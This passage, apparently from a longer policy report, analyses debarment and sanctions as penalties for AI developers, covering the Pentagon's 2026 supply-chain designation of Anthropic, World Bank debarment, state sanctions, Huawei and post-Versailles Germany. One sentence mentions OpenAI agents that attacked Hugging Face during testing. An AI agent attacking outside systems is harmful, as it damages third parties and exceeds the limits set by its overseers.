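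## Bars on doing business: World Bank debarment and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A bar takes away some of a company's customers but leaves its owners, managers and staff in place. Public bodies bar firms far more often than they close or restructure them. In 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, after a dispute over how the military could use its models. The bar was not a penalty for mishandling AI systems, but it gives some idea of how strongly a bar can affect an AI developer and how a government could abuse the power.

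### How the World Bank bars a firm

The World Bank lends governments money for projects such as roads and power stations. It bars firms that commit fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstruction on those projects. Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026) describes a two-tier system. Investigators take a case to the Bank's Office of Suspension and Debarment, which checks the evidence and proposes a sanction. If the firm contests it, a Sanctions Board with members from outside the Bank reviews the case from scratch. The Bank only has to show that the misconduct is more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

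The World Bank has usually started from a three-year debarment, which ends only if the firm satisfies the Bank that it has adopted a proper compliance programme. Sanctions can be lighter. AMLP Forum reports that a bidder called ADP received a sanction of one year and nine months for hiding a conflict of interest in a proposal for a project in Somalia.

Since 2010 the World Bank and four regional development banks have recognised each other's debarments if they last more than a year, so one offence can shut a firm out of projects on several continents. OpenSanctions, which compiles sanctions data, notes that the banks' process for sharing these decisions looks partly manual. The World Bank also extends sanctions to affiliates and successors, and labels them as such on its public list. If the Bank discovers the connection, a firm can't easily avoid debarment by working through a related or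 successor company.

The World Bank sanctions few firms and individuals. It sanctioned 224 from 2007 to 2013, or about 32 a year, according to the National Law Review. That total includes 39 settlements but excludes affiliates and other banks' cases. Compliance Week's *All Sanctions Board articles* gives 78 debarments for the year to June 2018. Mayer Brown found that complaints rose in the year to June 2025, while the number of sanctions held steady and the Bank put more emphasis on rehabilitating firms. The Bank's borrowers award thousands of contracts a year, so a firm that cheats may reasonably think it is unlikely to be barred.

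### Why US debarment is not supposed to punish

American federal agencies may debar a contractor only to protect the government, and the rules expressly forbid debarment as punishment. An agency official judges whether the firm is responsible enough to trust now. The firm normally receives notice and a chance to reply. If no court has convicted it or found it liable, the agency must prove its case on the balance of probabilities. A debarment generally lasts no more than three years and applies across the executive branch. Agencies can usually let existing contracts continue, and can make exceptions for compelling reasons.

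A company that dismisses the people responsible and tightens its controls can therefore avoid debarment even after a serious crime. This encourages reform once the authorities have caught a firm, but weakens deterrence beforehand. In the earlier formula, a firm that expects to avoid debarment by reforming faces a lower q, the chance that the penalty follows detection.

### What happens to debarred firms

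Debarment can seriously damage firms that depend on public contracts. In 2023 the economist Christiane Szerman published a study of Brazilian firms barred for corruption, using records that link employers to their workers. Compared with similar firms, barred firms shed jobs and were more likely to disappear from the formal economy. Their workers also lost earnings, although most of them presumably had no part in the corruption.

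Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Valerie Vendrzyk studied American companies accused of defrauding the military in the 1980s and 1990s. Smaller contractors lost market value and then government revenue, but the hundred largest lost almost nothing. The study covers investigations and indictments as well as suspensions, so it reflects the whole response to fraud, not just debarment.

Some firms keep winning contracts while they are barred. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that agencies had paid excluded companies because staff failed to check the exclusion list or the companies had used different identities. GAO selected individual cases, so its report cannot show how common this was.

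Other barred firms return openly. In 2013 the World Bank barred SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering company, and more than 100 affiliates for up to ten years over misconduct in Bangladesh and Cambodia. It lifted the bar in 2021, two years early, after the company had met the bank's compliance conditions. But SNC-Lavalin was also facing prosecution in Canada, so its reforms can't be credited to the debarment alone.

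It is harder to tell whether competitors behave better. In a 2017 economic model, Emmanuelle Auriol and Tina Søreide found that debarment could deter bribery where there are few suppliers and they value future contracts. But debarment also removes a competitor, which makes it easier for the others to fix prices. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pedro Robalo found that the threat of debarment reduced collusion, but bidders who remained after someone else's exclusion sometimes asked for higher prices. The participants were playing for small sums and knew the rules exactly. There is much less evidence from real markets, where a firm that gives up bribery after seeing a competitor barred is almost impossible to tell apart from one that never paid bribes.

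### Why agencies seldom bar large suppliers

An agency that bars its main supplier may have nobody else to buy from. In 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units after the company was found with a competitor's documents, but it granted waivers for launches it considered important. The suspension ended after 20 months. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012, after the company agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon disaster. It lifted the suspension in March 2014, when BP accepted five years of outside monitoring.

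Large companies can also afford to replace managers, hire compliance staff and negotiate, and they can let a subsidiary take the blame, as Purdue did in 2007. The few frontier AI developers would have all these advantages. An agency that had built its systems around one developer's models would also need months to replace them.

BP's suspension at least produced enforceable conditions. An agency could offer an AI developer a similar deal, restoring its access to contracts once outsiders had tested its safeguards. This would work only if the developer wanted government business enough to accept the testing.

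### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could identify and attack a target without a person's approval.

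In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks and that existing law did not account for how AI would change surveillance. Pentagon officials replied that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called it in real time. A commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably find that arrangement unacceptable.

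On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's chief, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use emergency production powers to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He later formally designated the company under two laws written to protect government technology from sabotage. Because each law has its own procedure for court challenges, Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C.

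### Two courts and two answers

On 26 March, the California court suspended the measures before it. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to one company's finances.

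Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond before barring it. Michael had written in his risk assessment that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the government no longer relied on that claim by the time of the ruling. Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

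Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that she still gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer had also filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform when needed. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

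Differences between the two laws partly explain the result. The law before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before Katsas covers "any person" who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that the second law does not require a bad motive, so openly enforcing a contractual restriction could fall under it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with deception and sabotage, and that the majority's reading would treat any contractor as a risk if it could enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

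The judges also disagreed about how much the evidence proved. One refusal occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation abroad. These facts weaken the case that Anthropic would sabotage a system, but they don't resolve the Pentagon's narrower worry about future models. Anthropic decides how to train them, and testing cannot prove that a model will never refuse a lawful order. The same is true of other developers' models, as the government conceded in California.

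On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, was among those who supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts the court will rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in November.

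### What the bar did to Anthropic's business

The designation hurt Anthropic's business immediately. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Lin describes harm to Anthropic's reputation and its relationships with customers and investors, but does not mention any loss of staff. Anthropic's researchers had little obvious reason to leave, since the company could still pay them and train models.

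Anthropic's sales then grew quickly. Particle News reports that annualised revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time the company confidentially filed to go public. Investors had just valued it at about $965 billion. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers were each spending at least $100,000 a year, according to Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*.

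The growth shows that Anthropic could thrive while excluded from the Pentagon's own supply chain. It does not prove that the original measures were harmless, because Lin had suspended the widest of them after four weeks. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.7 percent of February's annualised revenue. The company still warns in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026), though companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

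Parts of the government also found Anthropic's technology hard to give up, even after the government had publicly denounced the company. Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

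### How other developers responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI may have wanted the contract anyway, so the timing is weak evidence that the threat against Anthropic frightened OpenAI. But the Pentagon could replace Anthropic quickly, and OpenAI gained from its competitor's exclusion.

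Individual employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reported in March that trade groups representing Google, Apple and other large companies had asked Trump to reconsider the designation. Their members also sell to the government and could face the same treatment. One of those groups, CCIA, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling lets officials use a law against sabotage to force changes in ordinary commercial terms.

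The administration issued a separate order against Anthropic in June. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order. That kind of caution may not make AI systems safer, because developers can simply learn to avoid offending officials.

### How much force a bar could have

The effect depends mostly on whom the bar covers. Suppose the invented developer worth $100 billion faces a 10 percent chance of detection, and the government bars it every time it is caught. The losses below are made up, but they show the range:

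| Who must stop dealing with the developer | Loss to its owners if barred | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | $1bn | $0.1bn |
| Agencies, and contractors in their federal work | $5bn | $0.5bn |
| Every military contractor, in all its business | Up to $100bn | Up to $10bn |

Of these bars, only a boycott by government contractors could outweigh the $2 billion gained by cutting corners. Hegseth announced such a boycott in February. Amazon and Google both hold Pentagon contracts, and both have invested in Anthropic and supply much of its computing. If they had obeyed the announcement literally, Anthropic might within days have lost the machines that run Claude. Judge Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority to order one. According to Lawfare's notes of the hearing, a government lawyer told her the boycott was no longer part of the case.

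A state that wanted to close an AI developer quickly could pass a law barring government contractors from doing business with it. Cloud companies would comply to protect their own government contracts, and the state would not have to dissolve the developer. The developer might then be ruined before a court had examined the evidence, as Arthur Andersen was.

A narrow contract bar would do little about dangerous research. It would not have stopped OpenAI from testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a barred developer would still have its weights, staff and private customers. The threat of a much wider bar did not make Anthropic give way, even though it expected to lose billions. Anthropic said that removing the two restrictions would contradict its founding purpose. A developer that had merely been careless might give in sooner, because it could improve its testing without giving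 up a founding principle.

The government also undermined the penalty as an incentive, because a company has little reason to comply with a demand if it expects to be penalized either way. The government's lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract. She inferred that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the terms on 27 February.

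### Using exclusion for other ends

Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. If she is right, they were using general deterrence against criticism of the government, not against unsafe AI. When she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no. The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon was simply refusing to rely on a supplier that would not accept its terms. Any customer may do that, but the Pentagon, unlike an ordinary customer, can also tell a supplier's other clients to leave.

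Either way, the Pentagon barred Anthropic for keeping restrictions that the company considered necessary for safety. This power could make other developers less willing to refuse dangerous uses. It could also discourage them from publishing their models' weaknesses, if officials might later cite those weaknesses as security risks. Anthropic warns investors of "political backlash" over its position on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

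The World Bank gives firms several protections that Anthropic did not get from the Pentagon. Its investigators do not decide the sanction, and firms can contest the evidence before the final decision. The Bank also usually sets how long the sanction lasts and the conditions for release. At the Pentagon, Michael both negotiated the contract and wrote the risk assessment, although the regulations assigned the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The exclusion had no end date, and Anthropic learned the factual basis for it only after suing.

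Lawmakers who wanted to bar AI developers for safety failures could copy the Bank's separation of roles and require published evidence of a specific breach. They could allow emergency suspensions for a few weeks, with a hearing soon afterwards. The law should also say that refusing to sell for a particular use is not a breach, though an agency that dislikes a developer's refusal could still buy from someone else.

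## Economic sanctions on states

Hegseth's threatened boycott would have treated Anthropic much like a state under economic sanctions, by telling everyone else to stop trading with it. Like powerful companies, states under sanctions can absorb losses, find other suppliers and shift the harm onto people who did nothing wrong. They also keep their leaders, experts and laboratories, so sanctions have to work by changing the leaders' minds or by withholding something the state needs.

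Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, gives two examples of this resilience. After Britain and the UN imposed sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, in 1965, black people's incomes fell while white people's standard of living rose. In the 1990s, sanctions cut Iraq's national income by 48 percent for more than five years, but its government still did not give in.

Russia found new trading partners after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 percent, relative to its trade with countries that did not. But trading with India, China and Turkey became cheaper for Russia, and they think this could have offset its losses. Total trade does not show how well Russia replaced particular goods,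 such as advanced chips.

Governments are nonetheless using sanctions more often. There were about 600 programmes in 2023, up from about 200 a decade earlier, according to a survey quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Trade Sanctions* (2025).

### Why estimates of success disagree

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), has the best-known count of successful sanctions. They examined 174 cases from 1914 to 2000 and split some of them up, which gave 204 observations. They gave each observation two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender (the state imposing sanctions) got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an observation as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more.

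Pape checked the 40 successes that an earlier edition had claimed among 115 cases, and accepted only five. He concluded that force, or the threat of it, had settled 18 of the others. In eight, the target had made no meaningful concession, six were ordinary commercial disputes, and the evidence on three was unclear. Three of the five he accepted concerned issues he considered trivial, such as the Soviet Union's release of six British prisoners.

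*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, including 567 in which the sender only made a threat. Almost half were trade disputes. The UN Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an academic project led by Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho, studied 63 phases of UN sanctions since 1991 aimed at particular people, organisations or goods. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Yalcin and colleagues maintain, is the largest collection, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, but leaves out threats.

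| Source | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | The sender at least partly achieved its goal, and sanctions made at least a modest contribution | 34% |
| Pape | The target conceded a significant part of the demands, and nothing else, such as force, explains it better | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | The target gave in, partly or fully | 27% of all cases, 37.5% of those with a known outcome |
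| Morgan and colleagues, broad | As above, or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 41% of all cases, 56% of those with a known outcome |
| UN Targeted Sanctions Consortium | The UN largely achieved its purpose, and sanctions contributed | 22% |
| Global Sanctions Data Base | Separate grades for each goal, from total success to failure | 30–50%, in an earlier release |

The last figure comes from Exel Magazine, published by Drexel University, where some of the database's creators work. The newest release does not settle how often sanctions succeed, which Yalcin and colleagues call an open question. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) puts the academic consensus at about 40 percent, but any such figure depends on how success is defined and which cases are included. The rate found by Morgan and colleagues rises from 27 to 56 percent if they count settlements as successes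 and drop the cases with no known outcome.

Pape and Hufbauer's team disagree mostly about cases where force was also used. Hufbauer's team gave sanctions much of the credit for the end of white rule in Rhodesia, while Pape credits the guerrilla war. Pape's test suits a government that wants to know whether sanctions can replace military action. It is too strict for penalties on an AI developer, which a government would normally combine with inspections and lawsuits. Pape also rechecked only the successes, not the failures, so his recount could only lower the success rate. But Hufbauer's standard is lenient, since a score of 9 means only that sanctions helped modestly towards a goal the sender partly achieved.

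The UN consortium found that the success rate of sanctions depended on their purpose. Sanctions meant to change the target's behaviour succeeded in about 10 percent of phases, and those meant to restrict what the target could do, an aim close to incapacitation, succeeded in a little over a quarter.

Hufbauer and colleagues also looked for what successful cases had in common:

- Modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded 51 percent of the time. Demands for a change of regime or another major change of policy succeeded about 30 percent of the time.
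- Sanctions worked in 46 percent of cases where the two states had been on cordial terms, and in 19 percent where they had been hostile.
- Successful sanctions cost the target 3.3 percent of its national income on average, compared with 1.6 percent for failures. These averages leave out Iraq, whose losses were extreme.

Pape found no significant link between the cost of sanctions and their success, but so few successes were left in his data that he had little chance of detecting a link.

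### The selection problem

All these success rates could be misleadingly low if the threat of sanctions stops the states that are easiest to deter. Suppose 100 governments want to build a forbidden weapon, and a trading partner threatens to cut off any that tries. Seventy depend on its trade and drop the idea. The other thirty go ahead and face sanctions, and three then stop. A study that counted only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 10 percent, although 73 of the 100 governments ended up without the weapon.

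The threat of sanctions does not account for all 73 decisions, because some governments would have lost interest anyway. If 40 would have dropped the idea without any threat, the policy changed the decisions of 33. That number is hard to estimate because a government that never starts a programme seldom explains why.

Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that sanctions look weaker than they are because senders impose them mainly on targets that would rather suffer them than concede. Sanctions cost both sides money, so a target that would rather concede should do so before they are imposed, provided it believes the threat.

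Threats over security are often secret, so Drezner used 195 disputes in which American law required the government to make its threats openly. All were about trade barriers, workers' rights or environmental rules. He counted a dispute as a success when the target made a significant concession and carried it out.

| Subject of dispute | Threat only: cases | Threat only: success | Sanctions imposed: cases | Sanctions imposed: success |
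|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Workers' rights | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environment | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for trade barriers could be. The broader data from Morgan and colleagues show a similar but weaker pattern. If negotiated settlements count as successes, senders succeeded in 46 percent of the cases that ended with a threat and 37 percent of those in which they imposed sanctions.

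Governments still need to carry out some of their threats. The United States got no significant concession from the threat alone in 105 of Drezner's cases, and it imposed sanctions in only 60 of them. If it had never imposed any, fewer targets would have believed its next threat. Threats may also succeed much less often in security disputes, because it is easier to give way over fishing nets than over national defence.

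Some evidence suggests that sanctions also deter other states. Hufbauer's team cites a 2007 study by Petrescu, which found that sanctioning a country involved in a military conflict made that country and similar ones modestly less likely to start new conflicts over the next five years.

The evidence on companies has the same problem. The threat of punishment failed to stop Andersen, Purdue and the chameleon carriers. Firms that behaved well because they feared closure don't appear in lists of closed companies.

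### Miller's study of nuclear weapons programmes

Threats are less likely to deter a government from seeking nuclear weapons, because it may believe that its survival depends on them. The political scientist Nicholas Miller studied American efforts to stop their spread. Congress made the threat of sanctions more credible in 1976 and 1977 by passing laws that cut off aid to countries trading in certain technology for making bomb material, though presidents could still waive the penalty.

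In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) ran a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes in detail. He measured a state's vulnerability mainly by how much it depended on the United States for its economy and security.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University found that, after the late 1970s, the threat of sanctions deterred dependent states from starting weapons programmes. By his count, nearly a dozen states started one between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so afterwards. Miller calls those that still tried "insulated, inward-looking regimes", which had little to lose. The United States therefore imposed sanctions mostly on states that could ignore them, and the sanctions did not halt programmes already under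 way.

*Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller's doctoral thesis, adds an exception. A credible threat can stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and underestimated the risk of sanctions when it began. South Korea fits this account. It cancelled the purchase of a French plutonium-extraction plant in 1976 after the United States and Canada pressured it. Taiwan promised in 1976 to give up such work but continued, and the United States got its programme shut down only in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist defected with details of it.

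Reviewers in a scholarly roundtable published by ISSF were largely persuaded by Miller's later book on the subject. There are still several reasons for doubt:

- Other things changed in the 1970s. Most states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and exporters of nuclear equipment began to coordinate their restrictions. Comparing dependent states with independent ones removes some of this problem, because the treaty was open to both.
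- Dependent states often had American military protection, which gave them less need for a bomb. South Korea also had to fear that American troops would leave, so economic penalties may have been the smaller part of the threat.
- Few states started programmes after 1980, so one or two different decisions could change the statistical result.

A government can weaken its own threat of sanctions by lifting them when it needs the target's help. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, then restored the aid two years later because it wanted help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A government that relied on an AI developer's models for defence would face similar pressure to waive a penalty.

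A threat also loses force if the target expects sanctions to continue whatever it does. ISSF's roundtable cited Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran as a sign that one president can easily abandon another's promise. Miller (2019) recommends making relief prompt and meaningful once a state complies, and not withholding it over unrelated disputes. But Yalcin and colleagues found that governments seldom lift sanctions.

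### Huawei under US export controls

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, shows how far a technology company can recover with its own government's support. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, the trade blacklist the department later used against NSO. Prosecutors had accused Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran, and officials feared that China could use its equipment for spying. Foreign factories could still supply Huawei until 2020, when the department extended the controls to chips made for it anywhere with American tools. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best chips, stopped supplying it that September.

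Huawei's revenue fell 29 percent, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, a drop of about $40 billion. Part of the drop came from selling Honor, its cheaper phone brand, which the controls had led Huawei to split off in November 2020. Thousands of staff moved with Honor, which could buy American chips again because it no longer belonged to Huawei. Within two years it was one of China's best-selling phone brands.

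The rest of Huawei recovered more slowly. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. Huawei's revenue reached 862 billion yuan in 2024, only 3 percent below the 2020 figure. By 2025 it was selling a system of 384 linked AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system could do more calculations than Nvidia's rival system of 72 better chips, but that it used about four times as much electricity. Huawei also announced new AI chips for each year from 2026 to 2028.

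Huawei and its suppliers had still not caught up in chip technology or output at the end of 2025. The 2023 phone chip was made with older-generation technology than the chip TSMC had made for Huawei three years earlier. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC's newest process was still behind the processes TSMC and Samsung had introduced in 2020. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions.

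Gaps in the controls helped Huawei. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved licences for suppliers to sell it goods worth $61 billion. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to get TSMC to make more than two million pieces of silicon for its AI chips. SMIC also relied on foreign machines it had bought before the controls tightened.

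China still lacked the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype of one in Shenzhen, though it had not yet produced working chips. Export controls can block shipments of equipment more easily than they can prevent engineers from changing jobs.

The controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from SMIC and other domestic suppliers, which may have sped up the growth of the industry the controls were meant to hold back. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015 and would have spent heavily on it anyway.

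ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company smaller than Huawei, gave in after the United States cut it off from American parts in April 2018. It stopped its main operations within weeks. By June it had agreed to pay $1 billion, replace its board and senior managers, and accept compliance monitors chosen by the US government. ZTE had less money and fewer chips of its own than Huawei, and Washington offered it clear terms for lifting the ban. Huawei had time to stockpile parts after seeing ZTE cut off, and it never received a comparable offer.

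### Developers at home and abroad

A government has much more power over an AI developer within its own jurisdiction than over a foreign state. It can search the developer's offices, take control of its computers and prosecute people who continue the work. The developer cannot easily replace its suppliers as Russia did, because the government can also give orders to local cloud companies, and the developer has no army or central bank to help it hold out. The low success rates for sanctions on states are therefore a poor guide to how a domestic company would respond.

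Miller's distinction between starting and stopping does apply domestically. The leading developers have already spent many billions of dollars on frontier AI, so a new threat of closure would come after they have started. It would probably work better against activities they have not yet begun, such as a training run above a new legal limit, or against companies that have not yet entered the field. Passing the law early would help, as it seems to have done with Congress's laws of the 1970s, because a company could take the penalty into account before it invested. In the earlier deterrence condition, an early law raises q, the chance of closure, while g, the gain from breaking the rule, is still small.

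A company can pass costs on to others, much as Rhodesia's government did. If a fine or a limit on computing reduced an AI developer's income, its managers could raise prices or dismiss junior staff before cutting their own pay. A court could prevent some of this by restricting bonuses and payments to shareholders while the penalty lasted.

A government can usually do little more against a foreign developer than withhold money, chips and customers, and it needs other countries to help. Morgan and colleagues found that, by their strict definition of success, sanctions by several states succeeded 51 percent of the time and sanctions by one state 31 percent, although states may find it easier to recruit allies for causes already likely to succeed. IAI, an Italian foreign policy institute, reports that coordination between the United States and Europe has become much rarer under the second Trump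 administration. A small group of countries would be enough to withhold the most advanced AI chips, because these depend on a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

Even with that help, the developer's own government may pay for substitutes, as China's did for chips. Huawei took about three years after losing TSMC to release another phone with an advanced chip of its own design. A delay that long would matter far more in AI, where a model can fall behind its rivals within months. But export controls don't affect models a foreign developer has already trained, and it can keep running them on the chips it has.

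A foreign developer could also reject demands that a domestic one would have to accept, and its government might treat those demands as an attack on the country. Hufbauer's results suggest demanding something limited, such as outside tests of a developer's safeguards, rather than an end to its research. ZTE accepted American monitors when the alternative was closure. A developer with Huawei's resources would have less reason to agree, unless the offer included access to better chips than it could get at home.

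## Organisations dissolved after war or collapse: Germany, the Soviet Union and Iraq

A country that wins a war can go further than sanctions like those on Huawei, which leave a foreign state's laboratories and experts in place. It can abolish the loser's army, seize its companies and put their directors on trial, usually without an appeals court to stop it. After the First World War the Allies limited the size of Germany's army and abolished its General Staff. After the Second they broke up Germany's largest chemical company and tried the directors. The United States dissolved Iraq's army in 2003. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without an outside power dissolving it, and thousands of experts in dangerous technology lost their income, as AI experts might if a state closed the developer they worked for.

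### The German General Staff and the Truppenamt

The Great General Staff had planned Germany's wars since the nineteenth century. Article 160 of the Treaty of Versailles, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, required Germany to dissolve it and barred Germany from reconstituting it "in any form". The same article limited the army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. Other articles banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas.

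Hans von Seeckt, the last chief of the German General Staff, dissolved it in 1919. Its operations section became the Truppenamt, or "Troop Office", inside the defence ministry, and other sections moved to government departments, according to Historyasm's *Truppenamt and Treaty of Versailles* (2012). Seeckt ran the Truppenamt and then the whole army. He set up 57 committees to study the lessons of the war and gave many of the army's 4,000 permitted officer posts to men from the old staff. The limit was supposed to weaken the army, but it also left Seeckt with a small, carefully chosen group of experts. In 1935 Hitler's government stopped disguising the staff and renamed the Truppenamt the General Staff.

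Tanks and submarines were harder to hide than planners, so Germany developed them abroad. It trained fighter pilots and tank officers at secret schools in the Soviet Union and tested poison gas there. German shipbuilders opened an engineering office in the Netherlands that designed submarines for foreign navies, which kept the designers in practice. The arms maker Krupp developed guns with the Swedish company Bofors. Walter Lohmann, a German naval captain, put secret funds into front businesses, including a film company whose financial troubles exposed the scheme in 1927.

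All this was on a small scale, and the tank school trained only a few dozen Germans. Germany could not have fought a major war while the limits held, so the treaty incapacitated its army for more than a decade. But Germany could still expand the army quickly once a government decided to. In March 1935 Hitler announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, although the treaty allowed only ten. The Council of the League of Nations condemned the breach, but Germany continued to rearm.

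### Why the inspectors failed

The Allies sent a commission of military inspectors to Germany in 1920. The inspectors could go anywhere in the country and demand documents, and Germany had to pay their costs. They visited barracks and factories, compared what they found with the army's declarations, and supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles.

The inspectors were much less successful with the General Staff. An office that plans the next war looks much like one that manages a small army, and officers can keep their most important knowledge in their heads. German liaison officers accompanied the inspectors and often knew in advance where they were going, so units had time to hide things. The commission also had no authority in the Soviet Union, the Netherlands or Sweden.

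Most inspections stopped in 1923, after France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. When they resumed the next year, the commission found that Germany was still breaking the treaty, so the Allies kept their troops in Cologne for another year. But Britain preferred a settlement with Germany to further searches, and France could not hold out alone. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed Germany's secret military dealings with the Soviet Union, yet the commission left the following month as planned. The League could have ordered new investigations but never did. In March 1931, according to the U.S. State Department, the Allies' ambassadors still considered the results under Article 160 unsatisfactory.

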